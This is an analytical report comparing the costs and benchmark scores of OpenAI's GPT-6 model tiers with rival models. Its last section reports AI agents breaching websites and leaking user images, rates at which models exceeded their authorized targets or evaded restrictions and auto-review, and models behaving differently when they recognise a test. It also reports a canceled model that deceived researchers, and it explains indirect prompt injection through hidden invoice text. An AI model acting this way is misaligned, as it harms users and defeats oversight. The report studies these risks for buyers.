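> total cost per result = cost per accepted result + (share of accepted results that are wrong × cost of one error)

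For the extraction job with no review and no retries, Sol costs $1,235 more than Luna. If its error rate is one percentage point lower, it prevents 1,000 errors in 100,000 documents, so it pays for itself once an error costs more than about $1.24. A wrong amount on an invoice could easily cost that much in a clerk's time, but a misspelled supplier name in an archive that nobody reads probably would not.

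This break-even cost depends heavily on the gap between the error rates. If Sol's rate is only a tenth of a percentage point lower, the break-even cost is $12.35 per error. Going from Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra costs another $3,900, so if Astra prevents a further 1,000 errors, each has to cost at least $3.90. Running the job as a batch halves all these amounts.

The formula for accepted results assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, which is often false. Suppose the check accepts 90% of Luna's answers. If the failures are random, a second attempt reduces 10,000 failed documents to 1,000, and a third reduces them to 100. If the failures come from unreadable scans, all 10,000 will fail every time. The formula gives a cost of about $72 in both cases, but in the second case the job never finishes. A company should therefore limit the number of retries and send the remaining documents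 to a person or a more expensive model. The formula also assumes that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, but an agent that gets stuck may cost more because it can run for a long time before anyone stops it.

The acceptance rate is only as informative as the check. Suppose Luna gets 90% of documents right and Sol gets 95%, and the check passes every correct answer but also one wrong answer in five. It accepts 92% of Luna's answers and 96% of Sol's, and 2.2% of Luna's accepted answers and 1.0% of Sol's are wrong. The check has reduced a five-point gap in accuracy to a gap of just over one point in undetected errors. Sol now pays for itself once an error costs about $1.13, compared with 25 cents without a check. A good check therefore strengthens the case for the cheaper model. A careless check can seem to do the same, because it raises Luna's acceptance rate by passing more of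 its mistakes.

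## Checking the tiers against published test results

OpenAI published results from six tests when it launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. The results support using Sol for office and agent work, and they show Luna much closer to Sol at programming than OpenAI's descriptions suggest. None of the tests covers plain extraction or summarizing. OpenAI and the press agree that Luna should do this work, but little published test evidence supports that.

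### OpenAI's launch results

Huxiu's *GPT-6新模型掀桌，“白菜价”杀进DeepSeek腹地* (2026), a launch report on a Chinese business site, has the fullest set of figures. The table adds GPT-6 Astra's scores from other sources. Brackets show the effort setting where the source gives it. The last column compares Sol's cost per task with that of the Anthropic Claude model beside it.

| Test | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude model | Sol's cost per task |
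|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | – | 33.2% (xhigh) | 41.6% (max) | Opus 5: 26.9% (max) | 91% lower |
| Agents' Last Exam | – | 56.4% (max) | – | Opus 5: below 56.4% | About 60% lower |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 66.6% | 68.8% (max) | 68% (max) | Fable 5: 69.9% | About 80% lower |
| OSWorld 2.0 | – | 60.5% (xhigh) | 72.6% | Opus 5: 60.3% (medium) | About 80% lower |

Astra's scores on AutomationBench and DeepSWE come from separate runs by Artificial Analysis, so they are only roughly comparable with Sol's. OpenAI reported Astra's OSWorld score when it launched the model.

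Zapier's AutomationBench tests agents on office workflows that run across 47 tools, in departments from sales to human resources. Sol at xhigh effort beat both Astra at low effort and Opus 5. Artificial Analysis ran the test on 657 unpublished tasks, in which the agent has to work out how to operate each simulated application. Astra at max effort met every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of them. Opus 5 did so in 28.3%, close to the 26.9% OpenAI reported for it, so the two sets of results are probably comparable, which would put Astra about eight points ahead of Sol. Artificial Analysis also calculates a score that gives credit for partly completed workflows. Astra gets 68.5% on that score, so the scoring rule makes a bigger difference here than the choice between Sol and Astra.

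On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks from 55 industries, Sol at max effort scored higher than Opus 5 did at any setting.

OpenAI's internal factuality test uses anonymized conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. According to Newsroom America, GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol and came close to Astra. Luna at higher effort did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of conversations may favor the new models. If most of the flagged mistakes came from GPT-5.6 models, the test overrepresents questions that those models get wrong, and a new model could score better without being more accurate overall.

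Independent results suggest that Sol's improvement is real. Artificial Analysis measures a hallucination rate, which is how often a model that doesn't know the answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting it. At max effort, the rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, September 9, 2026). *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 60% for GPT-6 Sol.

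These rates also make Luna's result look less impressive, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it matched, nearly always guessed when it didn't know. Anyone using Luna to extract data should check whether it leaves a field blank when the document doesn't contain the answer, because an invented invoice number is harder to spot than a missing one.

### Independent scores and costs

Artificial Analysis combines ten tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. The table gives results from September, all at max effort.

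| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 | 27,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48 | $1.05 | 31,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | $1.99 | 29,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | about 38 | $0.07 | 51,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | $0.18 | 41,000 |

The score for GPT-6 Luna is an estimate based on Huxiu's report that both new models were roughly level with their predecessors. The score for GPT-6 Sol comes from Digital Matters. Artificial Analysis later put GPT-6.1 Sol four points above GPT-6 Sol and five above GPT-5.6 Sol, which confirms GPT-6 Sol's one-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

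A one-point gain is hard to reconcile with the large improvements OpenAI announced. They differ partly because OpenAI chose which tests to publish. Huxiu notes that the new models did better on some of Artificial Analysis' tests and worse on others. According to Digital Matters, GPT-6 Luna scored two points lower than GPT-5.6 Luna on the Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis' separate average of programming tests. Customers who switched from the old Luna to the new one for coding may therefore have gotten slightly worse results while paying about 60% less.

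The tiers differ less in cost per task than in price per token. At launch, Astra's tokens cost five times as much as Sol's and 100 times as much as Luna's, but its tasks cost only about three times as much as Sol's and about 47 times as much as Luna's. One reason is that Astra wrote the fewest tokens and Luna the most.

Astra's cost also depends heavily on effort, falling from $3.26 per task at max to $0.82 at low. A customer who would otherwise run GPT-6 Sol at max effort, for $1.05 per task, should therefore try Astra at low effort too. Astra won't necessarily do better, since Sol at xhigh scored higher than Astra on AutomationBench.

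### Why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and then 47

On September 3, Willison quoted Artificial Analysis as scoring GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol equally, at 61. Six days later, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 53 and GPT-5.6 Sol 47. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* shows that Astra's 61 was for max effort, on version 4.1.1 of the index. The 53 is also for max effort, so effort does not explain the drop, but it is from version 4.3.

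In between, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests with harder ones. Version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that had become too easy to distinguish the best models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It added AA-Briefcase, which simulates several-week office projects with thousands of files, and GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents. Version 4.3 added a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works by typing commands, and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench.

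The changes lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 14 points and Astra's by eight. The two models were tied on version 4.1.1, but Astra led by four points on version 4.2 and by six on version 4.3. A customer who reasonably decided from the index on September 3 that Astra was not worth its price could have decided the opposite on September 9.

The later version is the better guide for long agent tasks because it contains more of them. Tests with private questions or answers also make up 45% of it, compared with 20% before September 4, and AI companies cannot easily train their models on private answers.

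Costs also changed with the test version. Astra's average cost per task was $1.67 on version 4.1.1 and $3.26 on version 4.3, at the same token prices. Scores shifted even more on the Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 80 in July, but by September its score was 55.

Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index can't show whether a model has improved, because the tests change between versions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 57 on version 5, four points more than it scored in September on an earlier version.

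### Is coding only for Sol?

On DeepSWE, which consists of software engineering tasks in real codebases, Luna scored 2.2 points less than Sol. Huxiu reports that Luna did about as well as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 at medium effort, while costing 93% and 96% less per task, respectively. Judging by this test, Luna can take on some of the coding work. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a task on Luna costs a fifteenth as much as one on Sol. If the ratio is similar for coding, Luna could attempt a change several times, keep a version that passes the automated tests, and still cost less than Sol.

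But DeepSWE hardly separates these models. In Artificial Analysis' September results, Astra scored 68% on it and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72%, although Astra led 56% to 37% on Terminal-Bench. Huxiu reports a DeepSWE score of 74.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model whose off-peak price is only slightly higher than Luna's in Franzen's comparison. Since a model near the bottom of the price range beats one near the top, DeepSWE probably isn't measuring whatever makes the expensive model better. Artificial Analysis has since replaced DeepSWE with a version of FrontierCode in its Coding Agent Index, according to its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*.

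FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, applies a stricter standard: whether a change is good enough for a real project to accept. Experienced open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria, which cover design as well as correctness. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and the rest get a weighted score. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and matched Claude Fable 5.1 at xhigh effort, at a much lower cost. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on version 1.1.

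Version 2.0 of Cognition's test shows how a small gap between models can grow on larger tasks. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Astra led xAI's Grok 4.7 by 5.7 points on version 1.1 and by 14.2 points on version 2.0, where it scored 42.8% against Grok's 28.6%. The gap between Luna and Sol could also widen on larger tasks, because a larger change has more steps that depend on earlier ones.

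In Cognition's October results, Luna and Sol each had the highest score of any model that cost the same or less. Sol costs more than Luna, so it must also have scored higher. But GPT-6.1 Sol had replaced GPT-6 Sol by then, so these results are weak evidence of how large the gap was at launch.

For a software team, the results support trying Luna on small changes that automated tests can check, such as correcting the same outdated function call in a hundred files. Sol is the safer choice when a change affects several parts of a program or other programmers will have to maintain the result. GitHub gives similar advice, but OpenAI puts less emphasis on coding in its description of Luna than the model's scores justify.

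### Where Astra's lead is worth paying for

Among the tests with scores for both models, Astra's largest lead over GPT-6 Sol is 12 points on OSWorld 2.0, where an agent operates a computer. This gap may overstate Astra's advantage, because OpenAI used an offline version of the test for Sol and may have used different effort settings. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a score of 65.7% for even the older GPT-5.6 Sol, about five points higher than GPT-6 Sol's later score.

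Astra was also faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, taking about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, versus about 75. The difference matters more when an employee is waiting for the result than when the agent works overnight. Luna is worth trying for simpler computer work. At max effort, it scored higher on OSWorld than GPT-5.6 Sol did at medium effort, and it cost a tenth as much.

On AutomationBench, Astra completed about eight more workflows in every hundred than Sol. If each workflow costs as much as an average task in the Intelligence Index, using Astra instead of Sol adds $221 per hundred workflows, or about $26 for each extra one completed. That is worth paying if an employee on $60 an hour would need more than 26 minutes to finish a failed workflow. This estimate is rough because office workflows may cost less than the average task and the two scores come from separate runs, so a company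 would have to repeat the calculation with its own figures. Both models failed on most of the workflows, so someone has to check the work whichever model is used.

Mathematics is another of Astra's strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. These results support Franzen's advice to use Astra for hard mathematical problems, but they are weaker support for sending it every difficult programming job, especially for a company that can also buy Claude.

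The evidence is mixed for long office projects. On AA-Briefcase, Astra's Elo rating, which is based partly on comparing models' work in pairs, was about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead means winning about 63% of comparisons. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the best rating of any model for presentation. It also beat Astra by about 45 points on GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. Astra averaged 24 turns per task on that test and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it stopped too early.

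GDP.pdf is the closest of these tests to the document work that OpenAI and the press assign to Luna, but it is much harder. The questions cover 100 documents averaging 46 pages, and a model has to combine evidence from text, tables, charts and footnotes. An answer counts only if it meets every criterion experts wrote for it. In the September 9 results, Astra succeeded in 31% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. These scores are no reason to stop using Luna for invoices, but they show that summarizing a long contract with exceptions in its footnotes is a different kind of job from summarizing a two-page letter.

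Astra's lead over the middle tier also shrank quickly. On September 29, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.1 Sol one point below GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, at less than a quarter of the cost per task.

### The Claude comparisons and other limits

OpenAI compared Sol with Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 about 90 minutes before OpenAI's announcement, according to Digital Matters. OpenAI could hardly have tested the newer model in time, but customers reading the announcement were choosing between that model and Sol.

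Artificial Analysis' September scores, which cover ten tests, were 58 for Opus 5.5, 53 for GPT-6 Astra, 51 for Opus 5 and 48 for GPT-6 Sol. Sol scored lower overall than even the older Opus 5, although it beat that model on AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam. On FrontierCode 1.1, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6%, slightly more than Astra.

Opus 5.5 is a stronger competitor to Astra than to Sol. Franzen reported that Sol's tokens cost half as much as those of Opus 5.5. At that price, Opus 5.5 is much cheaper per token than GPT-6 Astra was at launch. But Claude models can use far more tokens. Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 output tokens per task to match Astra's score, while Astra used 27,000. A company that can buy from both suppliers should therefore compare the total cost of running its own tasks on Astra and Opus 5.5, not just their token prices.

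Effort settings also affect how to read OpenAI's comparisons. On OSWorld, OpenAI compared Sol at xhigh with Opus 5 at medium, where their scores were almost equal. This is a fair way to compare the cost of reaching a given score, but it doesn't show that Sol can match Opus 5's best score, which may come at a higher setting. More effort doesn't always help, though. On the Coding Agent Index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points higher at xhigh than at max.

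The harness can matter even more than the effort setting. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the standard one, which is the same for every supplier's models. The 37-point difference is larger than any gap between the tiers on the tests above. A company that runs Sol or Astra in its own software can't count on the scores OpenAI gets with a harness designed for its models.

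Good scores on public codebases may not carry over to private ones. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and migrating customers. The best of eight combinations of model and harness, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 38.8%. GPT-6 Astra came second. Each combination attempted every task eight times, but there were only ten tasks, too few for a reliable ranking. Still, the best score was far below the roughly 70% that several models reached on DeepSWE, so a software team should not expect Sol to complete 68.8% of its own jobs.

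## Whether cost per task is becoming the main benchmark

In September 2026 the technology news site Gizmodo called GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna "mini-Astras" and argued that cost-effectiveness is becoming the key AI benchmark. The nickname is misleading for buyers, because Sol and Luna differ a good deal from Astra and from each other. The argument is more accurate, since AI companies now compete on cost for most everyday work, but capability still comes first for jobs that cheap models can't do.

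### Are Sol and Luna small copies of Astra?

"Mini" suggests that OpenAI either built smaller networks of the same design or trained cheaper models on Astra's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's own statement, as reported by Newsroom America, is vaguer. It says that OpenAI used similar training methods for all three models and carried over the advances behind Astra's results in areas such as coding and factuality. Neither Newsroom America nor Huxiu mentions the models' sizes or distillation. Both techniques are common in the industry, so OpenAI may have used either, but similar training methods don't prove that it did. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Fortune's report on the day's releases, calls the new models lower-cost versions of the flagships, which is safer because it only describes the price.

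The nickname fits the models' writing style. Huxiu reports that OpenAI gave Astra's newer style to Sol and Luna, with less jargon, slightly shorter answers and clearer statements of what the model has and hasn't checked.

In September, "mini-Astra" was a roughly accurate description of Sol, if it means a model that does everything Astra does, only a little worse. It was less accurate for Luna, which was about three times as far behind Astra as Sol was on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The gaps also varied with the type of work, almost disappearing on DeepSWE but growing much wider at operating a computer.

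A cheaper model can be the better one. Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who thought GPT-6.1 Terra was probably better than Astra and Sol at technical communication, and about as good at computer use but much faster. A "mini" model also doesn't necessarily write less text. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Luna wrote almost twice as many tokens per task as Astra.

The description suits GPT-6.1 Sol better. Its score on the index was one point lower than GPT-6 Astra's. Wheatley (2026) compared it with Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, a week after GPT-6 Sol came out.

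### The price war of September 2026

xAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The next day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released Sol and Luna. In *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, Mills (2026) wrote for Axios that AI companies had competed for years to have the best model and were now turning to cost. Mills noted that rivals had wiped out much of Grok's price advantage within 24 hours.

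Anthropic had charged $5 for input and $25 for output for five versions of Opus in a row, according to Willison's *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war* (2026). It cut those prices to $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5 and reduced the price of cached input by 60%. Anthropic told Axios that the new model costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. The main input and output prices fell by only 20%, so Anthropic must also be counting on cheaper caching, fewer tokens or both.

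Chinese companies had been putting pressure on prices since at least the summer. When OpenAI cut the prices of GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in July, three weeks after their release, Axios reported that cheaper Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were forcing OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices. In September, Franzen compared token prices across the industry and found Luna among the cheapest models, though a version of Meta's Muse Spark and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash cost less for input and output combined. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost slightly more than Luna, at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output outside peak hours.

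Whether Luna or DeepSeek is cheaper depends on the job. Extracting data from 100,000 documents costs $65 on Luna without caching and would cost $93 on DeepSeek at off-peak prices. But at the off-peak price Huxiu gives, DeepSeek's cached input costs less than a third as much as Luna's. An agent session of 40 calls costs 6.7 cents on Luna with caching and would cost about 5 cents on DeepSeek if it used the same number of tokens. DeepSeek doubles its input and output prices at peak hours, which makes Luna cheaper for both jobs.

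Some of these prices look likely to last. OpenAI told Franzen that the new prices of Sol and Luna were permanent and that improvements in caching and in running the models had made them possible. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), an essay by its finance chief, Sarah Friar, says that GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier helped engineers improve the software that serves OpenAI's models, cutting the cost of serving them by 20%. Google, however, sold Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at introductory prices of $2 and $10 and scheduled both prices to double on December 1.

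Mills also argues that cheaper models increase usage, which would give companies a reason to keep competing on price. The trading firm Citadel Securities found that falling token prices were leading customers to use more AI and spend more on it overall. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had become the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, after its usage rose 172% in a week. This is good evidence that customers respond to price, but the increase came soon after the model's release and may partly reflect curiosity.

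The high cost of the best models had also made customers pay more attention to price. In August, Willison quoted Drew Breunig, who wrote that developers used to have little reason to economize, because a better model would soon arrive at the same price or less. Then Anthropic released Claude Fable, which Breunig found incredible but so expensive that "we started to think about what work went where."

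### Why cost per task is better than price per token

After the September launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that cost per task is the measure that really matters, according to Huxiu. He also thought no other product on the market could match Sol and Luna on it.

Altman's first point is right, at least as a criticism of price lists. In the fall, Willison reproduced a chart of what Artificial Analysis spent to run its whole set of tests on each model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same main token prices and the same score of 53, but testing Fable cost $13,129 and testing Astra $5,324. Grok 4.7's input tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's and its output tokens about an eighth, yet testing it cost $4,967. A customer who chose Grok over Astra from the price list, expecting to save at least 80%, would have saved 7% on these tests.

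Token prices became even less useful in the fall, because competitors copied Luna's. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember both launched at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on shorter prompts. But at xhigh effort, Artificial Analysis measured a cost per task of 10 cents for Luna, 12 cents for Ember and 25 cents for Haiku.

### What cost per task leaves out

Published figures for cost per task cover all attempts, including failures, so a model that gave up immediately on every task would have a very low cost per task. Willison twice asked Opus 5.5 at max effort for the usual drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. Both times the model was still reasoning when it reached its output limit of 128,000 tokens, so Willison paid $2.56 per attempt and got no drawing.

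Friar's essay proposes measuring the cost of a successful outcome, including time, retries, oversight and errors, which is a better measure than the published figures. OpenAI's *From Capability to Utility* makes the same argument. This argument helps OpenAI sell Astra, but the arithmetic is correct. In July, OpenAI advised businesses to decide what quality they need and then test where a more capable model improves the result. A business that hasn't decided what quality it needs can't tell whether a low cost per task is good value.

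Cost per task also changes with the effort setting. *OpenAI、Anthropic邀您进入“大模型折扣季”* (黄, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index at high effort, for $1.82 per task. At max effort it scored 58 for $5.98, more than three times the cost.

The software around the model can matter just as much. Friar reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth of the output tokens. The model stayed the same, but OpenAI changed how the system kept earlier reasoning and managed the text in the context window.

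Artificial Analysis' switch to harder tests raised cost per task even for a model whose token prices were falling. In July, The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* gave Artificial Analysis' cost per task as $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort and $0.21 for GPT-5.6 Luna. By September, Sol's had risen to $1.99 despite OpenAI's summer price cuts. Luna's had fallen by only 14%, although its token prices had fallen by 80%.

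Sellers choose which comparisons to publish. Summarizing OpenAI's AutomationBench result, Gangwar wrote that Sol reportedly outperformed Opus 5 at 9% of its cost, but did not name the test. The saving was smaller on OpenAI's other tests, and Sol scored lower than Opus 5 on the Intelligence Index.

OpenAI's 9% figure also compares Sol at xhigh with Opus 5 at max. If lowering effort from max to high cuts Opus 5's cost by as much as it cuts Opus 5.5's, Sol would cost about 30% as much as Opus 5 at high, which is still much cheaper.

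Other companies do the same. 黄 describes a test in which Anthropic had Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rewrite a networking program in another programming language. Opus took 9.5 hours to Fable's 12 and cost 51% less. The test covered only one project, which Anthropic ran and chose to publicize.

Altman's claim that nothing matches Sol and Luna is doubtful too. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat both on DeepSWE. Sol's tokens cost at least 13 times as much as DeepSeek's off-peak ones, so DeepSeek would have to use far more tokens than Sol to cost more on that test.

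### Capability still comes first at the top

OpenAI introduced Astra as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world," and its president said the "AGI era" had begun, referring to artificial general intelligence. Neither claim is about cost. Willison observed in September that the price war had reached only the models below the flagships, since Astra and Fable 5.1 still cost $10 for input and $50 for output.

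The flagships became cheaper in November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, and OpenAI followed a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. This 20% cut was much smaller than the 50% cut for Sol. Willison reported mixed early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and noted that it scored slightly lower than Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. When two models have the same token prices, customers look at the scores again.

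Some jobs are too hard for any cheap model. If Luna can't work out why a boiler fails early, a thousand attempts at seven cents each cost the company $70 without producing an answer. The relevant comparison is then between the cost of using Astra and the cost of an engineer's time.

### Plotting score against cost

Plotting each model's score against its cost per task avoids having to choose a single number. A customer can discard any model if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, where a higher score always costs more.

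The table applies this rule to six results from Artificial Analysis' September tests. Luna's score is an estimate.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Beaten by |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (max) | about 38 | $0.07 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol (max) | 48 | $1.06 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 54 | $1.82 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 47 | $1.99 | GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 (high) |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | $3.26 | Opus 5.5 (high) |
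| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $5.98 | – |

Astra, OpenAI's most expensive model, drops off the frontier because Opus 5.5 at high effort scored one point more for 44% less money. One point may be within the margin of error, but Opus would still be the better buy if the scores were equal. For a company that can buy only from OpenAI, Astra stays on the frontier because none of OpenAI's other models in the table scored above 48.

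A customer still needs a minimum score to choose among the remaining models. Someone who needs at least 45 should choose Sol, and someone who needs 50 should choose Opus 5.5 at high effort. Dividing score by cost would be a bad way to choose, because it would rank Luna far ahead even for a customer who needs 50.

The result may differ by type of work. 黄 notes that Astra still led Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench and on tests of scientific agents. According to Willison, Astra at max effort cost about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' coding index in early September and scored two points higher. A company that wants to automate office work should plot results for office work, preferably its own.

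The frontier also goes out of date quickly. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol, scored four points higher and replaced it on the frontier. It cost under 82 cents per task, less than a quarter of Astra's cost. Astra scored one point higher than GPT-6.1 Sol, so the rule would keep both if they were the only two models on sale, although few customers would pay four times as much for one point.

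By November, Luna had serious competition among low-cost models. On an Artificial Analysis chart that Willison described on November 10, Luna at xhigh effort scored about 23.5 for 10 cents per task, while Muse Ember at the same setting scored about 34 for 12 cents. Luna without reasoning scored only 9.5 for 7 cents, while Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort scored 19 for just over 4 cents. The chart's frontier included Ember at both xhigh and max, and GPT-6.1 Terra at low effort. These scores are not comparable with the September ones.

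Luna at xhigh costs less than Ember, so Ember doesn't displace it from the frontier, but the saving is only two cents per task, or $2,000 over 100,000 tasks. A company whose documents are simple enough for Luna can take that saving. If fixing Luna's mistakes would cost more than $2,000, Ember is worth testing.

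## Choosing a tier for agents that can act on their own

The cost calculations so far assume that someone can reject a bad answer and try again. An agent that can send messages, change files or spend money may do damage before anyone sees the answer, even when the job is easy. Suppose an agent has to update 300 prices in an online shop, but 12 of the products are locked. A good agent updates the other 288 and reports the problem. A bad one might exceed its instructions by finding an administrator's password and unlocking the 12 products, or hide the failure by reporting that all 300 prices are up to date.

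OpenAI's agents have overstepped. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports OpenAI's admission that its agents breached an Australian health statistics site and US government websites and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. In the summer they had also broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### What OpenAI measured in each tier

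After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is very hard or impossible. The tasks come from ExploitGym, where a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, to prove the attack worked. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks and added a second flag outside the authorized target, in the software that runs the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the target 48% of the time, while OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never did.

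This result compares two generations of flagship, so it is little help in comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Sol. The main source for the cheaper models is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), safety documentation dated October 7, the day OpenAI brought Sol to most paying ChatGPT users and Luna to free ones. Wallstreetcn reported the figures. In the table, lower numbers are better and a dash means there is no figure.

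| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Went beyond the authorized target | – | – | 48.2% | – | 0% |
| Misaligned outcomes in computer use | – | – | 22.0% | – | 2.4% |
| The same, with auto-review | – | – | 4.3% | – | 1.8% |
| Got around auto-review | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Got past restrictions despite warnings (max effort) | 27% | 15.9% | 34% | 28% | – |

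Auto-review is an automatic check in Codex that can block an agent's action before it happens. For the computer-use test, OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke misbehavior, so the rates of bad outcomes are much higher than a customer should expect in ordinary work. Adding auto-review to GPT-5.6 Sol removed about 80% of its bad outcomes. Switching to Astra without auto-review removed 89%, but Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much at the time, so a safeguard can reduce bad outcomes almost as much as a more expensive model. Companies that run agents in their own software can't assume they have this protection, because OpenAI says it normally provides auto-review in Codex and ChatGPT Work.

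The results on warnings are the least reassuring. Even GPT-6 Sol got past restrictions in its environment in 28% of tests, only six percentage points less than its predecessor. Luna, which costs a twentieth as much as Sol, got past them much less often. Luna may not be more obedient, since the test counts only successful attempts and Luna may have tried just as often but failed. Either way, the result for a customer is similar if the restriction is hard to get around, but a weaker model may still get past an easy one, such as a setting in a file the agent can edit.

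OpenAI ran these tests without system-level controls, so the rates should be lower in a well-protected product. It also warned that more capable models increasingly recognize when they are in a test, and sometimes mistake an obstacle in the test for an attack. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, which is a reason to be cautious about all the zeros in the table.

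### Instructions planted in documents

Someone can hide an instruction in a supplier's invoice, in white text on a white background, to make the model replace the bank account number. Planting instructions in material the model reads as part of its job is called indirect prompt injection. It matters for bulk extraction because the documents come from outside the company and nobody reads most of them.

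GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resistance to indirect injection, and GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80%. Both did better against direct attempts to override their instructions, scoring 99.99% and 99.79% respectively. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, argues that Sol's lower score matters more for agents that process outside material, which seems right. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a planted instruction extract data without the user doing anything.

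If the scores are the share of attacks that fail, about 4.2% of attacks succeed on Luna and 2.9% on Sol. But an attacker can send more than one invoice. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs 17 attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once against Luna, and 24 against Sol. Sol costs 20 times as much per token, but requires only seven more invoices from the attacker. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol, but even a much better score would not make it safe to let a model pay whatever account an invoice names.

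The damage from a malicious document depends mostly on what the model can do after reading it. If Luna only fills in fields and has no tools, a successful attack produces a false field, which a program can often catch by checking it against the company's own records. If Luna can also send email or make payments, the attacker can use those abilities too.

### Newer and more expensive versions

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but canceled it in late September. Gangwar (2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, the model deceived researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps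 GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within authorized scope and one on reporting its actions.

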